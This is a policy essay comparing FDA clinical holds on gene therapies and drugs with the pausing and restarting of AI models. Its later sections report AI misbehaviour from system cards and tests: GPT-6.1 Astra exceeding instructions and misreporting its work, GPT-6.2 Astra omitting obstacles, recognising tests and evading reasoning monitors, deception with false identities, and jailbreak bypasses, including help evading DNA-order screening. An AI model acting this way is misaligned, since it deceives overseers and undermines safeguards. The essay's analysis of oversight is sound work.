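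### What FDA stopped in January 2003

After the first case of leukaemia, the FDA put three American SCID trials on hold. Its outside advisers met on October 10, 2002 and said the trials could go ahead with new consent forms and monitoring for leukaemia, because the treatment had large benefits. None of the trials had restarted when the FDA heard about the second case on December 20 (Science, 2003).

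On January 14, 2003, the FDA stopped 27 more trials, bringing the total to 30. The new group included every trial that used a retrovirus to put genes into blood stem cells, whatever the disease. Pollack (2003), in *Gene Therapy Trials Halted*, put the number of patients in the 27 trials at several hundred and quoted Philip Noguchi, a senior FDA official, as seeing "no evidence that the subjects in these 27 trials are actually at risk". No leukaemia had appeared in those patients, but this was only mildly reassuring because the French boys had seemed well for more than two and a half years.

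NIH's letter to researchers went further than FDA's order, urging them to stop using retroviruses to put genes into any kind of blood cell, including mature T cells. Carl June, of the University of Pennsylvania, stopped an HIV trial in response, although researchers had followed patients with T cells modified this way for hundreds of patient-years without a case of leukaemia. Steven Rosenberg, a cancer researcher at NIH, objected that patients with advanced melanoma typically lived for less than a year, so a leukaemia that takes three years to appear was not much of a threat to them.

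On February 10, NIH's advisers voted 10 to 0 to narrow the advice. They recommended the gene therapy only for boys with SCID-X1 who had no suitable donor or whose transplant had failed. They found too little evidence to stop other retroviral trials, which could continue if researchers weighed the risks and monitored patients. The FDA eased its own halt in April.

FDA had not published a list of the 27 trials, according to CBS News, which makes it hard to tell which American ones restarted first. There is a clearer account of what happened in Germany, where regulators had recommended a halt to all trials with retrovirally modified cells in September 2002 and reviewed them one at a time the following February:

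| German trial | Decision in February 2003 |
|---|---|
| Donor lymphocytes with a "suicide gene", which lets doctors kill the cells if necessary | Continue with a new consent form |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | Continue after changes to the protocol |
| HIV | Continue with a narrower group of patients |
| Chronic granulomatous disease, another inherited immune disorder | Stay on hold until at least April |

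The reviewers considered the patients' age and disease, the type and number of modified cells, and how much those cells were likely to multiply. Lymphocytes are mature cells, so they were less likely than stem cells to produce leukaemia years later.

### Did FDA choose the right class?

Two more of the nine successfully treated French boys later developed leukaemia, bringing the total to four, and the cases appeared three to six years after treatment (*Current Advances in Retroviral Gene Therapy*). A child in a similar British trial also developed leukaemia. One of the five children died. The halt could not have helped the French boys, because they had all received the gene before it began.

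The danger also appeared in trials for diseases other than SCID-X1. In a later German trial for Wiskott-Aldrich syndrome, which also used a retrovirus to modify stem cells, only one of ten patients had a serious side effect within two years. By five years, seven had leukaemia, according to *Insulators to Improve the Safety of Retroviral Vectors for HIV Gene Therapy*. Two patients in a trial for chronic granulomatous disease developed myelodysplasia, a bone marrow disorder that can turn into leukaemia.

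FDA's class therefore looks well chosen. Halting only the three SCID trials would have been too narrow, because the virus could also cause cancer in people with other diseases. NIH's wider class included modified T cells, which turned out to be much safer and led to several approved cancer treatments. In 2023 FDA began investigating whether those treatments occasionally cause T-cell cancers. The next year it required a warning on all of them but let doctors keep using them.

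Scientists also redesigned the virus, removing the enhancers at its ends and using a weaker switch inside it to turn on the therapeutic gene. In 2014 Salima Hacein-Bey-Abina and colleagues reported on nine boys with SCID-X1 who had received the new version. Seven recovered working T cells, and none had leukaemia after one to three years. That follow-up was too short to rule out later leukaemia, but the researchers found fewer insertions near LMO2 and other cancer genes than with the old version.

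The redesign reduced the risk but did not remove it. Bluebird bio's Skysona, a gene therapy for a brain disease, uses a virus that lacks the original enhancers but still contains a strong viral switch for turning genes on. By 2024, seven of the 67 boys in its trials had developed blood cancers.

### Painkillers, infant vaccines and a shared virus

FDA has since halted trials of several related products on at least three other occasions.

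| Products | Trigger | Scope | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibodies against nerve growth factor | Rapid joint destruction | Three companies' drugs, except in terminal cancer | June 2010 to March 2015 for tanezumab | Trials resumed, but no drug reached the market |
| RSV vaccines for infants | Five severe infections among 40 vaccinated babies | Children under 2, and those aged 2 to 5 who had never had RSV | From 2024; still in force that December | Moderna dropped its vaccine; cause unknown |
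| Sarepta's gene therapies | Three deaths from liver failure | Several trials and one product on sale | About a week for sales to boys who can walk | Sales to other patients did not resume |

Nerve growth factor makes pain-sensing nerves more sensitive, and drug companies hoped that antibodies against it would relieve arthritis and back pain. In June 2010 FDA stopped trials of Pfizer's antibody, tanezumab, for both conditions after some patients' joints deteriorated unusually fast. These patients had arthritis, which itself damages joints. In December, a patient who took Janssen's antibody for back pain and had no known arthritis developed dead bone in the hip. FDA suspected that the damage came from blocking nerve growth factor, and by January 2011 it had also stopped Janssen's and Regeneron's trials.

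An outside panel voted 21 to 0 in March 2012 to let research on arthritis pain continue. Joint damage had been more common in patients who also took ordinary anti-inflammatory painkillers, so the panel wanted trials to exclude those drugs, according to BioCentury's *Fulranumab regulatory update*. The hold on tanezumab lasted another three years, largely because of animal studies, as Mullard (2015) reported in *Drug developers reboot anti-NGF pain programmes*. In 2021 FDA staff concluded that tanezumab caused joint destruction and relieved pain only modestly, with no convincing advantage over existing painkillers. A panel voted 19 to 1 against Pfizer's plan for managing the joint risk, according to Healio's *FDA panel rejects Pfizer's tanezumab for osteoarthritis pain over risk-benefit doubts* (2021). Pfizer stopped developing the drug that year. FDA was right to suspect the whole class, but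 the longer trials after the hold were still useful because they were needed to find out whether careful use could make the drugs safe enough.

The evidence against the infant RSV vaccines was much weaker. In a Phase 1 trial of two Moderna vaccines, five of 40 vaccinated babies had severe infections, compared with one of 20 on placebo (Fortune's *Moderna pauses its RSV vaccine trial for children* (2024)). If the vaccines made no difference, at least five of the six cases would fall in the vaccinated group by chance about a third of the time.

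The result was alarming because an earlier RSV vaccine had made the disease worse in a 1960s trial. Of the 20 vaccinated infants who caught the virus, 16 went to hospital and two died. Moderna paused enrolment on July 17, 2024 and told FDA two days later, according to CIDRAP's *Pediatric RSV vaccine trials on hold, FDA says*. By December, FDA was holding enrolment of young children in trials of RSV vaccines generally (Contemporary Pediatrics (2024)). Its advisers met that month but could not identify the cause, and did not vote on whether the trials should resume (BioPharma Dive). The hold was broad because the cause was unknown. If researchers had known that Moderna's technology was to blame, FDA could have let trials of other types of vaccine continue. Stopping the trials also did less harm than it would once have done, because doctors could protect babies with the antibody nirsevimab.

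Sarepta's products carried different genes in the same virus, AAVrh74. Two boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, which was already on sale, and an adult died in a trial for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy. In July 2025 FDA put Sarepta's limb-girdle trials on hold and asked the company to stop shipping Elevidys. It also revoked a platform technology designation, which helps a company use data on one product to support applications for others that share its technology. It's only fair to count deaths against a company's next product if good results with the same virus can count in its favour.

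The hold on the trials had little immediate effect. Two days earlier, Sarepta had paused all but one of its limb-girdle programmes for business reasons, and the remaining one had already treated all its patients, as Global Genes reports. Elevidys mattered more, but because it was an approved product, FDA first asked Sarepta to suspend US shipments. Sarepta refused, then agreed within days, citing the need for a good relationship with the agency (BioSpace's *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys*).

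Both boys who died had lost the ability to walk. Such patients are usually older and heavier, so they receive more of the virus because doctors set the dose by weight. After investigators found that the death of an eight-year-old in Brazil was unrelated to Elevidys, Sarepta resumed shipments for patients who could walk, but not for others (AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025)). That November, FDA added its strongest warning and limited the label to patients who can walk, so the final halt covered only some of a single product's patients.

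### What would count as a class of AI systems?

The closest AI equivalent of a shared virus is a shared base model. For example, OpenAI builds several versions of GPT-6 on one base, and a fault in that base could appear in all of them. But further training might remove the fault from some versions or make it harder to detect, so a regulator would still have to test each one.

Models can also share a training method. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, and another company that trains on similar ratings could get the same result from an unrelated base model. To halt every such model, a regulator would first have to identify them. Companies rarely publish which reward signals they use or how they weight them, so the regulator would need legal power to demand this information.

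Most proposals in Congress define a class by capability or by the computing power used in training. For example, the FRONTIER Act would cover any developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations (*Congress moves at tech pace*). Developers can work out this number before training begins, which makes the rule easy to apply. But the number of calculations is a rough guide to danger. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, could write the exploit code in the Amazon report that led to the June order against Anthropic.

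A class defined by use is the easiest to recognise, because a regulator can see what a product is for without knowing how it works. AI companions for minors are the main example. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban them. The next month, Character.AI, one of the largest companion apps, stopped letting people under 18 have open-ended chats with its characters. A bipartisan bill from June 2026 would instead require safer design and parental settings (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (2026)). Like FDA's limit on Elevidys, such rules protect the people thought to be at greatest risk and leave the product available to everyone else, but they work only if companies can tell who is under 18.

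### Proposals to ban or slow the most capable AI

The widest halt proposed in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23, 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a company that broke the ban would face what they call the "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

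The definition could cover models already in use. It includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. On the day Sanders announced the plan, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence (Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026)). The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra had invented false identities to deceive people. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, but a regulator that took this wording literally might have to remove leading models from sale.

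The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would give the government "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to one of its sponsors (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). That power resembles a hold on a single drug. But the draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They call SAFE the strongest of the current bills, but criticise the 18-month delay before most of its measures would take effect.

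Some people inside AI companies, as well as the companies' critics, want controls on AI. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to make it possible to slow automated AI development deliberately (Office of Rep. Whitesides). They did not ask for a pause. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI urged the UN Security Council to set safeguards. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not ignore such warnings and called for a single set of global standards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same meeting that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or create new global bodies to constrain it (Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

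President Trump also opposes international control and describes AI as a race with China that the United States must win. Some groups worried about AI have doubts about a ban too. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

### Could a regulator halt AI models the way FDA halted gene therapy?

FDA could act quickly in 2003 because it knew about every American trial. Each trial had an IND describing the virus, cells and patients, so officials could pick out the 27 that modified stem cells and check side-effect reports from all retroviral trials. No government has a comparable record of AI models. The FRONTIER Act would create part of one by requiring large developers to register and to report serious incidents, including cases in which a model deceived its developer to get around controls.

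FDA also had help from abroad. It had no authority over the Paris trial, but the French researchers privately told it about the second leukaemia and had kept samples that let scientists find the cause. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China had discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Such a system would be a start, but a laboratory that reports a dangerous model to a rival government may also reveal what the model can do.

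France, Britain and the United States stopped SCID trials within a few months of each other without a treaty, and Germany likewise halted trials that used retroviruses to treat other diseases. Each country was protecting its own patients, so it had good reason to stop even if the others did not. With AI, much of the danger falls on people in other countries, and a country that continues while others pause may gain an economic or military advantage. This is the best argument against a pause in one country alone, and Casar acknowledges that some in the industry make it. The Sanders-Casar bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the American pause would take effect whether or not these were in place.

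The argument is weaker if the danger comes from a developer's own systems. A company that can't control its agents puts its customers and neighbours at risk even if a foreign rival is equally careless. OpenAI accepted this to some extent when it paused training of its most advanced models in September without waiting for its competitors.

A class halt could not recall model weights already public, but a government could stop companies from hosting those models or training new ones. Training a frontier model takes large data centres, which are hard to hide and easier to regulate than copies of a file. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on AI data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The moratorium would slow harmless uses of AI as well as dangerous ones,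 and existing data centres could continue to train models.

The gene therapy holds stopped doctors from treating patients, but scientists could keep working on safer viruses in the laboratory. A pause on AI development could stop the equivalent safety research if researchers need advanced models to learn how to control them. A government could avoid this by exempting safety research, though it would have to prevent companies from relabelling ordinary development as safety work. It could instead pause only the release of new models, but that would not protect against a model that escapes during testing.

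## What must be shown before a halt is lifted

Many halts are temporary, so someone has to decide whether it is safe to start again. When a trial is on clinical hold, FDA sends the sponsor a letter listing the problems the sponsor must solve. AI companies have mostly restarted under conditions they set themselves or worked out with officials while the product was offline.

### How FDA lifts a clinical hold

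To fix the deficiencies listed in the hold letter, the sponsor may need to run new studies, change how it makes the drug or redesign the trial, according to NIH. It then sends FDA a complete response, which has to answer every deficiency. FDA asks sponsors to put the words "CLINICAL HOLD COMPLETE RESPONSE" in large, bold letters at the top of the cover letter. The response must leave out anything that does not concern the hold, even lesser problems that FDA raised in the same letter.

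FDA must reply within 30 days of receiving a response that it considers complete. If an answer is missing, FDA has up to 30 days to say so, and a new 30-day review begins when the sponsor supplies it, so one omission can delay the decision by a month or more. If the sponsor sends extra information during the review, FDA can either consider it in the time left or restart the 30-day period.

FDA can then remove the hold, continue it and explain why, or remove it in part, for instance by allowing a low dose but not a high one. Under the regulation, a trial can resume once the sponsor corrects the deficiencies or "otherwise satisfies the agency" that the trial can proceed. A sponsor can therefore also get a hold lifted by showing that the original concern was mistaken, as Novavax seems to have done when it changed the diagnosis of the participant in its vaccine trial.

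If FDA misses its deadline, the trial stays stopped, and FDA only has to telephone the sponsor to discuss how the review is going. A new IND, by contrast, takes effect after 30 days if FDA does nothing. Keeping the trial stopped is reasonable because FDA has already identified a specific problem, but it leaves the sponsor with little leverage if the review runs late. For fiscal 1999 to 2002, FDA's target was to answer at least 90% of complete responses on time.

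### ARD-101: heart changes at twice the dose

ARD-101 is an experimental drug for Prader-Willi syndrome, a genetic disorder that causes constant, severe hunger. It activates bitter taste receptors in the gut, which is meant to release hormones that make people feel full. In February 2026 its developer, Aardvark Therapeutics, paused dosing in a Phase 3 trial called HERO and in an extension in which every participant took the drug, after routine monitoring in a separate study of healthy volunteers found changes in the heart's electrical activity. The changes later reversed. Those volunteers had taken 1,600 mg twice a day, double HERO's target dose, according to BioSpace's *Future of Aardvark's Prader-Willi Drug in Doubt*.

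On May 14 Aardvark Therapeutics (2026) announced that FDA had put all studies under the IND for ARD-101 on hold. The company was still discussing the hold with FDA on August 11, according to its second-quarter results (Aardvark Therapeutics (2026)), and FDA lifted it in October. Chief executive Tien Lee said "we completed the work necessary to allow for the resumption of clinical studies", quoted in FPWR's *FDA Lifts Clinical Hold on ARD-101 for Prader-Willi Syndrome* (2026). The Biotech Times' *Aardvark Therapeutics wins FDA lift of ARD-101 clinical hold* (2026) reports that further heart studies found no events at therapeutic doses.

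This evidence supports restarting at those doses, but it does not show that the changes at 1,600 mg were a fluke. Analysts at the investment bank William Blair had worried in May that the drug's mechanism might cause them, which could leave only a narrow range of doses that both work and are safe. A narrow range is risky because people who take the same dose can have quite different amounts of the drug in their blood. Small studies can also miss rare effects. If 100 people took therapeutic doses without a heart problem, the risk could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three.

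Even after a sponsor responds successfully to a hold, it may still have to redo much of its trial. Aardvark cannot resume HERO or its extension because both have ended, so it plans to design a new Phase 3 trial with FDA. HERO results that Aardvark shared on October 23 show that hunger-related behaviour improved slightly more on ARD-101 than on placebo up to the eighth week. After dosing stopped, the ARD-101 group returned almost to its starting level, while the placebo group kept more of its improvement. FPWR, a research charity that has invested in Aardvark, warns that the numbers were small and do not establish that the drug works.

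### Natalizumab: back on sale with the risk still there

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, reduced relapses of multiple sclerosis by about two thirds in its main trial. The drug stops white blood cells from leaving the bloodstream and attacking nerves in the brain. FDA approved it in November 2004. Three months later its makers, Biogen Idec and Elan, suspended sales and trials because two trial participants had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that often kills or severely disables. PML is caused by the JC virus, which many people carry harmlessly but which can multiply in the brain when fewer immune cells are there. Natalizumab's benefit and its danger therefore probably come from the same effect.

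The companies then looked for more cases. Researchers soon identified a third in a man who had taken natalizumab for Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, and whose death his doctors had attributed to a brain tumour. In 2006 Tarek Yousry and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 3,116 trial participants whom doctors had checked for PML. They confirmed no further cases and put the risk at one in 1,000 after an average of about 18 monthly doses (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000).

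The FDA let trials of natalizumab resume in February 2006. In March its outside advisers, who also heard from patients who wanted the drug back, recommended returning it to the market. Sales resumed that summer under strict conditions. Doctors were to prescribe the drug by itself, generally to patients for whom other treatments had not worked. Only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres could handle it, and every patient had to enrol in a monitoring programme. Staff asked about new symptoms before each infusion, and doctors examined patients at three months, at six months and every six months after that.

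In July 2008, two European patients taking natalizumab alone developed PML. Some had hoped the drug would be safer alone, because both of the earlier multiple sclerosis patients with PML had also taken interferon. By the end of February 2012, doctors had confirmed 212 cases among 99,571 patients, or 2.1 per 1,000, according to Gary Bloomgren and colleagues in the same journal. That rate was about twice the earlier estimate but within its range.

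Monitoring after the restart also showed who was most at risk. The risk was about 11 per 1,000 for patients who had antibodies to the JC virus, had taken natalizumab for more than two years, and had previously used drugs that suppress the immune system. It was less than 0.1 per 1,000 for patients without the antibodies. Doctors can now use a blood test to help many patients avoid this risk. The trials before 2005 had too few cases and too few patients on long-term treatment to show these differences.

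### ChatGPT in Italy

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people, had no clear legal basis for training on their data and did not check users' ages. It also said ChatGPT could give false information about real people. OpenAI responded by blocking access to ChatGPT from Italy.

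On April 12 the authority published a list of conditions, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to their data being used in training, and give them a way to get false information corrected or deleted. It also had to ask users their age, plan a stronger age check and run a publicity campaign. ChatGPT returned on April 28.

OpenAI could meet these conditions in under three weeks because they mostly called for notices, forms and promises. It told the authority that correcting a false statement in the model was not yet technically possible, so it offered deletion instead. The model still tended to make things up about people. The authority let Italians use ChatGPT again before it had settled the main legal question, which was whether OpenAI had an adequate legal basis for training it. The investigation continued for another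 20 months, and in December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for lacking that basis. OpenAI said it would appeal.

### Gemini's images of people

When Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people in February 2024, it promised to test the feature extensively before turning it back on. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said a few days later that he hoped to have the feature back within weeks, but it took six months.

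Google brought back images of people at the end of August with a new model, Imagen 3, starting with paying users in English. It did not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, depictions of children, or very violent or sexual scenes. Google said it had improved its test questions and had staff try to provoke bad results, but it included no test scores in its announcement.

Starting with paying users was a sensible precaution because far fewer people would be exposed if Google had to stop again. This resembled natalizumab's return to registered clinics, although Google had no equivalent of examining patients every six months. But anyone with access could easily check whether the original fault had gone.

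### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June export order against Anthropic came with no public list of problems to fix, so the company worked out the conditions for lifting it with officials over the next two weeks.

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. On June 26 the government approved its return to a set of US organisations. This makes sense if the main concern was who could use the model, because the government could check a short list of organisations but not everyone with a Claude account. Fable 5, the public model, needed a technical fix.

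Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report, and CAISI tested it. The government lifted its controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak may then get through part of the margin without reaching anything harmful. Anthropic describes the Amazon bypass this way. A wider margin protects against more jailbreaks but makes the model less useful to programmers.

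Anthropic also made commitments that go beyond the reported bypass. It will give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them about serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government tests. It has set up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock and a programme for outside researchers to submit them. These measures are useful, but they are the company's own promises, and Anthropic wants the rules written into law for every developer.

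### From GPT-6.1 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so it had no service to restore, but it faced a similar decision when it had a successor ready. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation.

The table uses OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), which sets out the main findings of the system card, the safety report published with the model.

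| Test result | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Improper actions in simulated workplace tasks | Fewer |
| Most alignment tests | About the same |
| Leaving out known obstacles when it reports on its work | More often |
| Signs that it recognises a test | More |
| Evading monitors that read its written reasoning | Better at it in some tests, which makes it harder to oversee |
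| Resistance to jailbreaks | Fell during development; OpenAI partly fixed this by changing what the model refuses |

GPT-6.1 Astra, the cancelled model, exceeded its instructions and misreported what it had done. On this evidence, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its instructions but more likely to omit obstacles, such as a missing file, from its reports. OpenAI added instructions in Codex that substantially reduce these omissions but do not change the model. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, it cannot show how much of GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty OpenAI removed.

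Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thinks equal scores are a bad sign. If a model increasingly recognises tests and behaves better in them, it may score the same while behaving worse in real use. That is a good reason to trust the scores less, but it does not prove that the behaviour got worse. The findings on monitoring are also easy to overstate. Similar findings that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra came largely from tests in which researchers had told the model to evade the monitor.

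GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which concerns how much a model could speed up AI research. OpenAI increased its monitoring in response. Mowshowitz gives the company credit for that but doubts the measures would be enough if they were needed most.

### Comparing the conditions

| Product | Who set the conditions | Written beforehand? | Evidence required | Who checked it | Monitoring afterwards |
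|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD-101 | FDA | Yes, in a hold letter | Answers to every deficiency; heart studies | FDA | Normal trial monitoring, once a new trial begins |
| Natalizumab | FDA | No; FDA settled them during the review | A search for more cases; benefits weighed against risks | FDA and outside experts | Questions before every infusion; regular examinations |
| ChatGPT in Italy | The Garante | Yes, about two weeks before the return | Notices, ways to object, an age question | The Garante | Later deadlines and an investigation |
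| Gemini's images | Google | Only a promise of extensive testing | Whatever Google chose | Google | User feedback |
| Fable 5 | US officials, in talks with Anthropic | No public list | A fix for the reported bypass | Anthropic and CAISI | Jailbreak reports, shared with officials |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | No public list | Tests, mostly against GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI and some outside testers | More monitoring by OpenAI |

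The AI restarts took between 18 days and about six months, while natalizumab took 15 months to return to general sale. Part of the difference is that a developer can run thousands of tests on a model overnight, whereas doctors had to call back and scan thousands of people. But none of the AI restarts required evidence about what had happened to users. Such evidence would matter much more before restarting a chatbot that had fed people's delusions than it did after a model produced a faulty picture of George Washington.

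With written conditions, the company knows what to fix and outsiders can check whether it did. Anthropic is drafting a related proposal with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They would score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find it. If weaker models can do everything in Amazon's report, that bypass would score low on the first measure. The scores would help officials judge whether to halt a model, but the proposal does not specify what a company must show to have the halt lifted.

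An outside check is less useful if the tester cannot properly test the final product. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. In drug trials, when the FDA identifies a problem, it also decides whether the sponsor has solved it.

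### Fixing the reported fault but not its cause

The example everyone has seen is a clear target for a developer under pressure to restart. The developer can train the model or a classifier on that example until the fault no longer appears, without fixing the underlying weakness.

Fable 5's new classifier is open to this objection. Blocking one technique in over 99% of cases does not say how well the safeguards would resist a different one, and Anthropic accepts that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Even the known technique may be worth repeating. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who made *n* attempts would succeed at least once with probability:

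1 − 0.99ⁿ

That is 63% after 100 attempts. The real danger is probably lower, because Anthropic looks for patterns of misuse and says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

GPT-6 Astra provides more direct evidence of the problem. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a "honeypot" test, which gives a model a tempting chance to break the rules, misbehaviour fell from 55.4% with Sol to zero with Astra. In realistic work environments it fell only by a factor of two or three. In simulated use of Codex, behaviour that users would strongly object to was about half as common with Astra, while milder faults hardly changed.

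The essay goes too far in concluding that OpenAI had trained away the faults it tested for without fixing the underlying misalignment, and that the pattern is hard to explain otherwise. GPT-6 Astra may have recognised the honeypot as a test, or a real improvement may have eliminated the easiest cases first. Still, anyone who had seen only the honeypot result would have greatly overestimated how much safer the model was in ordinary work. Six days after release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and clarified which tests it had built after training.

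The same question arises with a fault that outside testers found in GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio, a group that studies biological risks, tested early versions with some safeguards switched off to test the others. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that, with its biological classifiers off, the model refused only 2.1% of a set of requests for help evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders. Earlier models had refused them all. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions a week later. With the classifiers still off, the new version refused every request.

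Versions with full safeguards refused every request throughout, so users would have faced another barrier even without the fix. SecureBio was also able to test the fix, unlike the UK institute with GPT-5.5. But a perfect score on the test that exposed the fault is weak evidence that the cause is gone, because OpenAI knew what the test measured. A stronger check would use new requests of the same kind, written by people who had not seen the fix, and OpenAI would not see the requests until the test was over.

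Natalizumab's makers could not remove the cause of PML without losing the drug's benefit. The FDA let the drug return anyway, but limited who could take it and had doctors keep looking for new cases. An AI developer that cannot find the cause of a fault could similarly restart with a small group of users and decide in advance which results would make it stop again.

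## What the public is told about a halt

When the FDA puts a drug trial on hold, it must explain its reasons to the sponsor in writing within 30 days, but it does not publish them. AI companies that pull back a model can choose how much to reveal. OpenAI once published a detailed account of its mistakes, while Meta gave no reason for closing Galactica. California, New York and the European Union now have laws that require developers to report some AI incidents, but the reports go to officials and stay mostly confidential.

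### Who learns why a trial is on hold

Under the rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Availability for public disclosure of data and information in an IND*, FDA will not confirm that an investigational new drug application (IND) exists unless someone has already made it public. Someone who has taken the drug can ask FDA for any safety report about their own use of it, but the rule gives them no right to reports about other participants. Ulrich and Lurie (2025) confirm in *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* that the agency does not release the safety or efficacy data behind its holds. Pink Sheet had to file a freedom-of-information request to find out how many holds FDA's biologics centre had imposed.

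The public therefore usually depends on the sponsor to disclose a hold. US securities law requires a publicly traded company to disclose anything a reasonable shareholder would probably consider important. A hold nearly always meets that test for a small company with one drug. A large company with dozens of drugs may decide a hold does not, and a university or privately owned company has no public shareholders to inform.

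A company may have little to say about a hold at first, even if it wants to be open. Goodwin's *Clinical Holds* (2020), a law firm's guide, warns that a company may have to tell investors about a hold before it has FDA's detailed reasons, and advises learning as much as possible from the first phone call. Delaying the announcement is also risky. Advaxis, a cancer vaccine company, announced a hold five days after hearing from FDA, and its shares fell 25.8% in after-hours trading, according to Scrip's *Advaxis Sinks On Delayed Disclosure Of Clinical Hold*.

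### FDA publishes some rejections, but not holds

Since July 2025, FDA has published many of the letters in which it declines to approve a drug. These "complete response letters" are unrelated to the complete response that a sponsor sends to get a hold lifted. The first batch had more than 200 letters, mostly about drugs that FDA later approved. In September 2025, FDA added 89 about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release new letters promptly.

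FDA kept that promise for about seven months. It stopped publishing rejection letters in April 2026 after an anonymous company challenged the policy through a law firm, then posted more in July, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*. The disclosures seemed to have stopped again by November 12, according to Liu's (2026) *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.

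FDA does not appear to have ever extended the policy to clinical holds. The rule it planned to propose in October 2026 concerns rejection letters and "not approvable" letters, according to RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*. Ulrich and Lurie want FDA to acknowledge which products are in trials. They say this would make it possible to publish hold letters. They point out that companies had themselves announced 97.6% of the approval applications they filed in 2016, so secrecy about those applications protected very little. The same may not be true of INDs, since a company starting Phase 1 has more reason to hide its plans from competitors.

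In 2001, two years after Jesse Gelsinger's death, FDA proposed being much more open about trials of gene therapy and trials that transplant animal tissue into people, by publishing safety data and study plans from their INDs. It argued that these treatments could endanger people outside the trial, for instance if a recipient passed on an infection (BioCentury's *FDA proposes IND data disclosure*). FDA dropped the proposal 15 years later (FDAnews' *FDA Withdraws Rule Proposing Public Disclosure of IND Data from Gene Therapies*, 2016).

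### What companies leave out

FDA can see both its own letters and what companies tell the public about them. In 2015 FDA researchers led by Peter Lurie, who later co-wrote the transparency report with Ulrich, compared rejection letters with company press releases. Companies issued no press release for 18% of the letters, and for another 21% the release contained nothing that matched the letter, according to BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015). RAPS's *FDA researchers make case for more transparency* gives more detail:

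| Content of FDA's letters | Total | Matched in a press release |
|---|---|---|
| All statements | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Statements about efficacy | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters that called for a new trial | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters that reported more deaths among treated patients | 7 | 1 |

Some of these omissions are harmless, because a letter can list many small problems and no press release would repeat them all. Leaving out a higher death rate, as companies did in six of seven cases, is much harder to defend.

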